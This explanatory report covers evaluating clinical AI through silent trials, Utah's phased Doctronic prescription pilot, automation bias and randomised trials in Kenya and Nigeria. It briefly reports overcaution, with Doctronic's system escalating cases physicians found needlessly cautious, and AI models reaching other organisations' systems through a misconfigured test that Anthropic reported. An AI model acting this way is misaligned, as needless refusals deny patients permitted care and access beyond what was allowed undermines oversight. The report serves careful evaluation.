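A system can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Two measures are needed to see why. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it leaves alone. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that 2% of 10,000 people have the condition:

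- Of the 200 people who have it, the system flags 160 and misses 40.
- Of the 9,800 who don't, it wrongly flags 10%, or 980.
- It therefore raises 1,140 alerts, of which 160, or 14%, are right.

The system is right about 8,980 of the 10,000 people, an accuracy of about 90%. A system that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate, even though it would find nobody.

The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how common the condition is. If 20% of people had it, 67% of the same system's alerts would be right. If developers tested it on records in which half the people had the condition, 89% would be right, and hospital staff who expected that performance would see a much smaller share of correct alerts. If 2% of people had it, the system would need a specificity of about 98.4% for even half its alerts to be right.

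Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. Staff make about six unnecessary checks for each person they find, which may be worthwhile if a nurse spends two minutes looking at a chart for each check. The same error rate would be indefensible if each alert froze a family's welfare payment.

### Running a silent trial

During a silent trial, researchers store the system's hidden output on each live case and later compare it with what happened. Recording each prediction before anyone knows the outcome prevents much of the timing problem in the Epic case. Nobody acts on the output, so the system cannot yet influence outcomes in ways that hide its errors, a problem discussed in the section on monitoring.

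Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a case from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model uses ultrasound images of babies with swollen kidneys to predict which of them have an obstruction that will need surgery. Good predictions could spare the other babies painful tests. On a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUC of 0.90. Between August and December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without telling the clinicians its predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

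The team noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructions were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The team had used these patients to find the fix, so they no longer provided an independent test. The team retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 other patients, in which the AUC was about 0.91.

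A silent trial needs a pass mark that covers false alarms as well as missed cases. Kwong and colleagues aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, because missing an obstruction would be especially harmful. The broken model would have passed on that target alone, because it flagged everyone, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. In the second trial, sensitivity was at least 97% and specificity was a little over 50%.

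The team also checked results by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that included an obstructed kidney, but some groups were tiny. The second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model detected all six, but even if each scan came from a different girl, that result would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 61%. An organisation worried about a particular group has to recruit enough people from that group, or state openly that it does not know how well the system works for them.

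Comparing the system's output with what happened can also mislead if the trial is too short. Doctors may follow a baby with swollen kidneys for several years, so a short trial can count a child as healthy who will need surgery later. Comparing the output with staff decisions is quicker but shows less. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a system that tracks feverish illness in four districts. High agreement is encouraging if the workers are usually right, but this measure counts shared mistakes as successes and penalizes the system when it is right and the workers are wrong. In the welfare office, reviewers would need to examine a sample of applications themselves, including some on which the caseworkers and the system agreed.

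Silent trials can measure more than accuracy. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, they can also show whether the necessary data arrive reliably, whether the output comes in time, and whether staff could cope with the number of alerts. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* adds calibration, which means that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk should turn out to have the condition. Kwong and colleagues timed their software, which took less than a minute per prediction, and surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model run silently on 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The researchers compiled its results by month, which can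 reveal a decline that a single average would hide.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of silent trials in health care that Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues published the same year. Some trials concentrated on technical measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and left out how the model performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that the trials also differed widely in their terminology. Anyone who reads that a system "passed a silent trial" therefore has to find out what the researchers measured and what result would have counted as a failure. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, but a project called CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants the trials to become mandatory.

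An organisation also has to run the silent trial before it depends on the system. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals were already relying on sepsis alerts, so only the old version ran silently while the new one sent alerts. Those alerts may have prompted doctors to order more tests and antibiotics. Because the study's definition of sepsis included both, the new version could have looked more accurate than it was. The researchers consider a large effect unlikely, because the rate of sepsis did not change.

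Testers should check that a test is isolated from the real world rather than assume it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly closed tests to the internet, where its models gained access to other organisations' systems.

### How people respond

None of these methods can show what people will do with the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that a silent trial cannot establish whether a system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. In the alert example, the 160 correct alerts help patients only if staff act on them. Staff who see six false alarms for each correct alert may start to ignore alerts. If they acted on a random 40% of them, they would reach 64 of the 200 people with the condition. Or they may trust the alerts too much (automation bias) and give 980 healthy people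 unnecessary treatment. A silent trial would produce the same figures in either case.

Milind Tambe, who leads the research on PAWS, met this problem in Malaysia. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) reports that rangers there refused to follow the patrol routes his team gave them, which were based on the system's analysis. Poachers also adapt to the rangers' movements, so the suggested routes have to keep changing, according to Save the Elephants. A system running silently doesn't change the patrols, so poachers have nothing new to adapt to.

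## First use under human review

A silent trial ends when somebody starts to act on the system's output. To limit the risk, an organisation can have a professional check every output before it takes effect, then relax the checks in steps as evidence builds up. In the welfare office, caseworkers might begin by signing each decision the system drafts. Later the system could send out decisions itself while caseworkers read all of them the next day, and later still they might read only one in ten.

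Each step changes how much harm a mistake can do. While caseworkers sign each decision before it goes out, a wrongful refusal that they notice affects nobody. If they read decisions the next day, the family already has the letter, and the caseworker can only correct the refusal quickly. If they read one decision in ten, nobody looks at most wrongful refusals unless the family complains. The office saves little work while a person handles every case, so it always has a reason to move to the next step.

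Utah has published unusually detailed documents on an AI system that is meant to go through these steps. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which the system, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions, at first with a physician approving every renewal.

### The three phases of the Doctronic pilot

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to run a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes certain rules for a limited time so that companies can test a product under supervision. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions. But Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

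The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A renewal goes as follows:

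1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

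Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. The amount of routine checking by physicians falls from phase to phase.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Effect of a wrong renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | None, if the physician notices it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The patient may already be taking the drug |
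| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The patient may take the drug without any physician seeing the case |

The agreement's case-review protocol lists benchmarks for each phase. In phase one, they are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The protocol sets no pass mark for any of them, so an agreement rate of 80% would satisfy it as well as one of 99%. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, although Doctronic must report any harm it learns of.

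The Office can therefore judge the results however it likes once it has seen them. It can stop the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but this power comes with no rule for when to use it.

### Which cases count, and how many physicians read

After the pilot began, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy changed the rule for moving to phase two, so accounts of the pilot conflict. The signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all drugs. Under the later rule, given in the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. Both versions also require the Office's approval.

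The change makes the test much stricter. The pilot began with 191 drugs, so 250 patients would have averaged 1.3 per drug if each had renewed one. A long run of uneventful renewals for blood pressure pills could have ended physician review of a blood thinner that no physician had ever checked. Grouping the drugs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner, so if the new groups follow those classes, most of the 250 patients could still be renewing aspirin.

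The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so 250 prescriptions may be for far fewer than 250 people.

The sources also conflict on phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, which would be 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases. But the agreement requires physicians to review every case, and the Office's list of changes to the contract does not include a reduction. Full review is therefore the rule, and the 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

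### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. The last column below converts the reported percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| – first physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| – first physician wanted more information | 9% of recommendations | 65 |
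| – neither physician accepted the recommendation | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| AI declined to renew and passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| – physician agreed | 69% of these cases | 193 |
| – physician found this overcautious | 31% of these cases | 87 |

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The uncertainty in the agreement rate depends on that number. If there had been 200 requests, the AI would have recommended 144 renewals and physicians would have agreed with about 131, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%.

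Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been careful, but the company needs a high agreement rate to advance. The Office has started an independent review.

The 97% reached by adding a second reviewer is a weaker figure than it looks. The second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had questioned, and a recommendation counted as appropriate if either physician accepted it. This procedure could raise the rate but not lower it. If both physicians had decided by tossing a coin, 75% of the recommendations would have counted as appropriate. A fair check would also send the second physician some cases that the first had approved, without revealing which were which.

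State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because no system can agree with every physician when physicians disagree among themselves. However, equally frequent disagreements can involve different kinds of mistakes. Two physicians may disagree over whether an eight-month-old blood test is recent enough, while a physician may disagree with the AI because it missed a dangerous combination of drugs.

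About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and its physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, which the Office considered unlikely to harm typical users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Putting safety first is reasonable, but the Office could measure whether patients get their medicine sooner during phase one. Otherwise, it would have to decide on phase two without knowing what patients gain in return for the extra risk.

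Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated out of overcaution. Physicians have looked at those cases, so there is some evidence that approving them is safe. But, as with a lowered alarm threshold, the new setting might also approve other requests that the old results don't cover. The Office said it was not rushing to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic changes the setting, the count of 250 should start again.

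### The medical board's demand for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter demanding that the state immediately suspend the pilot, which they had learned of only after its launch. They argued that a renewal requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, they also wrote that people with medical backgrounds must review every such proposal before launch.

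The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was checking every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but much less helpful for phases two and three, which the board also had reason to worry about. For those phases, the state promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before advancing, but gave no figure for it. The Office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

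Others objected specifically to the later phases. Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. In a letter to the board that June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to work independently. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was clear, independently validated evidence, including on whether the system misses significant problems.

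Critics also objected that the system cannot see most of a patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not declining kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a hospital letter that stopped the drug. The Office concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It also points out that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue certain refills from dispensing records alone.

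The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, but still serve those who decline. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. The Office undermined this argument in the same memorandum by proposing that patients taking any of three blood thinners be required to have current laboratory results on file. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The Office's list of contract changes includes removing flecainide but not the blood-thinner checks, although Doctronic may have adopted the checks without a contract change.

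Physicians had checked the drug list before the launch, but the state still removed a drug from it four months later. This supports the board's complaint that the first review was not thorough enough. It also shows a benefit of starting under supervision, since the state could remove the drug while a physician was still approving every renewal.

### Later pilots with pass marks

Utah's later agreements are more precise. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

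Doctronic's results would fall far short. At an agreement rate of 91%, physicians would question about 22 of 250 recommendations, and even at 97% they would reject seven or eight. If overcautious escalations also count as disagreements, the agreement rate across all requests was about 85%. The comparison is rough, because Legion's system covers fewer drugs and the two pilots may define agreement differently, but it shows the importance of a number that the Doctronic protocol omits.

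A pass mark of 98% on 250 requests also separates better systems from worse ones fairly well. A system would pass about 89% of the time if its true rate of disagreement with physicians were 1%, and about 13% of the time if that rate were 3%. The main weakness of the test is that it treats all disagreements alike, so a system with four disagreements would pass whether they were about paperwork or dangerous renewals.

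In October 2026 the state expanded the programme with three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, whose system can issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its work daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The other two pilots, in which August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, had not begun by early October. The state also brought in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

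The Office's FAQ gives stricter general conditions for pilots that start new treatment, such as Nolla's. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To advance, a system needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions, such as pregnancy, under which the system must not prescribe. This rule gives dangerous mistakes more weight than harmless ones, which an agreement rate alone would not do. A serious adverse event returns the system to full physician review.

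The Doctronic agreement was due to expire in late October 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has yet to decide whether to continue it, in an FAQ that already covers the new pilots. The office does not report there that any group of medications has reached phase two, so the state approved three more systems before its first prescription pilot had publicly advanced beyond phase one.

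### How much a clean record can rule out

Suppose a system completes 250 cases and harms nobody. The true rate of harm may still be well above zero, and a short calculation shows how far. If each case carries an independent probability p of harm, the probability of no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, the highest rate that the clean record leaves open is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

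(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the source of the 0.6% that 500 harmless conversations with Tessa would have left open.

| Cases without harm | Highest rate still plausible | Harms per 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
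| 250 (end of phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (end of phase two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Doctronic would need about 30,000 cases without harm to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. That is 24 times the 1,250 cases in the first two phases. If one harm occurred, the upper limit on the harm rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases. One harm in 1,250 cases would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to 0.38%.

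The calculation also depends on somebody noticing any harm that occurs. A drug renewed for 90 days can damage a patient's kidneys long after the physician has closed the case. The tested cases must also resemble later ones. The first people to try an AI prescription service may be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than later users, which would make the early results look too good.

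In phase one, physicians stop the bad renewals they notice, so a lack of harm shows only that the AI and the physicians are safe together. Physicians will no longer be there to stop bad renewals in phase two. To learn how safe the AI is alone, the Office has to count the recommendations that would have caused harm if nobody had stepped in. The number 250 is still small for that count, but the count at least measures the AI's own safety, which phase two will depend on.

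Whether 30,000 cases is too many to ask for depends on how often ordinary renewals harm patients, and the Office's memorandum doesn't give that rate. Physicians' own renewals harm some people, and patients can also come to harm when a slow renewal leaves them without medicine. If ordinary renewals harm one patient in 500, a system that harms one in 1,000 would be an improvement, and 3,000 cases without harm would be enough to show that its rate is no higher than one in 1,000. The Office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That estimate can't substitute for the missing rate, because it covers every reason for missing medicine, including cost, and nobody has yet shown that Doctronic's service reduces the number of deaths.

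### Whether the reviewer catches mistakes

All of these steps depend on physicians noticing when the AI is wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, give reason to doubt that they will.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

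Explanations of a model's predictions may not help reviewers much when the predictions are wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

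Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult ChatGPT advice that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the other half could consult advice without those errors. The group with the flawed advice scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the other group.

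The size of the effect may be quite different in Utah. These experiments used artificial cases and difficult diagnoses, and checking a renewal is usually easier. Doctronic's reviewers also questioned 9% of recommendations, so they were not simply approving everything. But physicians who check hundreds of routine renewals, nearly all of them fine, could still stop looking closely.

Automation bias makes the agreement rate hard to interpret, because reviewers who miss more of the system's errors agree with it more often. If 50 of 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong and reviewers never object to a correct one, reviewers who catch every error will agree with the system 95% of the time, while those who catch none will agree 100% of the time.

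| Reviewer | Wrong renewals caught | Wrong renewals missed | Agreement with the AI | Passes a 98% mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 96% | No |
| Hurried | 10 | 40 | 99% | Yes |
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 | 100% | Yes |

The system is the same in every row, but it fails with the careful reviewer and passes with the other two, so the reliability of a strict pass mark depends on the reviewers. If the company employs them, a strict mark also gives it more reason to prefer hurried reviewers.

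A partial solution is to have physicians record their own decisions before they see the AI's, since a physician who has already seen the AI's decision may just go along with it. But in Utah, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent hospital stay, the physician and the AI could agree on the wrong decision because both relied on the same incomplete history. For a random sample of patients, a physician should therefore take a new history and review the full medical record.

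The state could also test the reviewers directly by adding invented patients with known errors to the real cases. If physicians caught all of 60 such errors, the rule of three would put the share they miss at no more than about 5%. If they caught only 12 of the 60, or 20%, the state could use that rate to correct the agreement rate. For example, the hurried reviewer in the table objected to 10 of 1,000 renewals. If that reviewer catches a fifth of the errors, another 40 probably got through. This method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so physicians from outside the company should write them.

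## Randomised trials of effects on people

To measure an AI system's effect on people, researchers have to compare how people fare with and without it. Even if every physician who reviews the system's output approves of it, the system may not help patients, because nobody acts on the output or because the action doesn't work.

### Why users and non-users are hard to compare

The easiest comparison is between people who used a system and people who didn't. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, could have made this comparison in 2024 with the first version of AI Consult, a tool that comments on a clinician's notes. Clinicians had to press a button to get comments and did so in about 60% of visits, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

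Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool has no effect whatsoever, that clinicians mostly consult it about difficult cases, and that treatment fails in 8% of difficult cases and 2% of easy ones:

- Clinicians use the tool in 600 visits, of which 400 are difficult. Treatment fails in 32 + 4 = 36 of them, or 6%.
- They don't use it in 400 visits, of which 100 are difficult. Treatment fails in 8 + 6 = 14 of them, or 3.5%.

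A useless tool can look harmful if clinicians use it more often for sicker patients, or helpful if the most careful clinicians use it most often. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as age and diagnosis. But a clinician may use the tool because something about a patient seems wrong, and notes rarely mention that.

If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, difficult cases are equally likely to end up in either group, and so is anything else that affects the outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it. Researchers then have to compare the groups as originally assigned. If they dropped the visits in which clinicians ignored the tool, the groups could again differ systematically in ways that affect the outcome.

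Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but the groups in any one trial can still be unbalanced, and randomisation doesn't fix a badly chosen outcome measure. Both problems occurred in the AI Consult trial.

### AI Consult's first study

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks what they have written so far. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow mark offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it.

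Penda gave the tool to half its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Independent physicians who read visit notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The difference grew once Penda started actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. Employees of Penda and OpenAI wrote the study, so both organisations had an interest in a good result.

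Errors in notes are a process measure, which tracks how work is done rather than what happens to people. A tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes can lower the error count even if the patient gets the same treatment. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

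The error figures also suggest that any effect on patients would be small. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one treatment error in every 13.9 visits. If that is a 13% reduction, the reviewers must have found treatment errors in about 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, so most of the errors made no difference that patients had noticed by the time of the call.

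### The randomised trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how the same tool affected patients. Between April and July 2025 they ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups of people instead of individuals. Each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it.

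It made sense for the researchers to assign officers instead of patients, because an officer who learns from an alert about one patient may treat the next patient better too, even with the tool switched off. Korom and colleagues had seen signs of such learning. Over their study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

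Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This means the odds of failure, which are the chance that treatment fails divided by the chance that it doesn't, were an estimated 23% lower with the tool. The interval includes 1, the odds ratio that would mean no effect.

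### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Patients whose officers had the tool did slightly worse in the raw figures but better in the adjusted figures. The reversal is possible because officers with and without the tool were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

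An example with invented figures shows the effect of such an imbalance. Treatment fails more often at clinic A than at clinic B, perhaps because clinic A's patients are sicker.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 patients (1.0%) |
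| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 patients (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 patients (1.75%) |

Patients who got the tool do better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of them attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

The adjusted figure is the fairer one for AI Consult, but a result that changes direction after adjustment calls for some caution. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. A separate random draw within each clinic would have prevented much of the imbalance. The researchers describe drawing officers in blocks of four,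 six or eight and do not mention separate draws by clinic.

### How much information the patients carried

Assigning officers instead of patients has a price. Two patients of the same officer tend to have more similar outcomes than two patients of different officers, because the same person's habits affect both. Each extra patient of the same officer therefore adds less information than a patient of a new one. The design effect measures the loss:

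design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients per officer, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between officers rather than between patients of the same officer. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of independent patients who would provide as much information.

The trial had 9,347 patients and 103 officers, or about 91 patients per officer. With an illustrative intracluster correlation (ρ) of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, so the 9,347 patients provide about as much information as 4,900 independent observations.

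| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (officers make no difference) | 1 | 9,347 |
| 0.0056 | 1.5 | about 6,200 |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | about 4,900 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | about 1,700 |
| 1 (all patients of an officer have the same outcome) | 91 | 103 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 (the second row) and used it to choose a sample large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%.

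Korom and colleagues' figures suggest that halving treatment failures was too much to expect. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevents are as serious as the rest, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures, a fall from 2% to about 1.74%. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 85,000 independent patients. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, puts the number of people needed to detect a meaningful difference at about 139,000.

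Penda could not have reached such numbers by running the trial for longer. As each officer sees more patients, the equivalent number of independent patients approaches a limit, which is the number of officers divided by ρ. With 103 officers and a ρ of 0.01, that limit is 10,300. At the same ρ, a trial that needs 85,000 independent patients would have to include at least 850 officers.

### What improved, and what may explain the null result

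The trial did find improvements in officers' work. The expert panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and when the officer had the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Patients whose officer had the tool spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient.

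More specific measures of care did not improve. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were too small to show much. For example, only 59 patients received malaria drugs.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel considered their choice unjustified in 716. This is the opposite of automation bias, because officers often didn't use advice that experts considered good. However, the review covered only visits with a red alert, so it cannot show how often the tool gave a green mark to a dangerous plan.

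Several explanations fit the lack of a clear effect on patients.

| Explanation | Evidence from the trial |
|---|---|
| The tool helps, but too little for this trial to detect | The adjusted estimate favours the tool, and the trial was large enough only for a halving |
| Officers did not act on good advice | They fully followed fewer than one red alert in five |
| Notes improved more than care did | Experts preferred the notes, but specific measures of prescribing and diagnosis did not improve |
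| Fourteen days was too short | Untreated high blood pressure rarely causes harm within two weeks |
| The two groups influenced each other | Officers shared clinics, and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some who should not have had it |
| The tool does not help patients | An odds ratio of 1 lies inside the interval |

Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a case to Michigan Public that illustrates the problem with the 14-day time span. A four-month-old boy came in with what looked like a cold. The tool displayed an alert about his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, Njeri said, "That child would have just gone home." If he had, his cold might have cleared up within 14 days, and the trial could have recorded a successful treatment even though the defect had been missed.

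The interval's lower limit is 0.55, so the tool is unlikely to halve treatment failure. The researchers estimate that it causes at most about one extra failure per 1,000 patients. That is reassuring about common problems, but they go further in their abstract and call the tool "safe". Only 31 patients died or went to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without, and the researchers set no non-inferiority margin in advance. They acknowledge in their discussion that the absence of a difference is not evidence of equal safety.

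### A Nigerian study with two plans for each patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested directly whether better notes mean better care. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. Each of 660 patients went through the following steps:

1. A community health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan.
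2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker wrote a revised version.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician later rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

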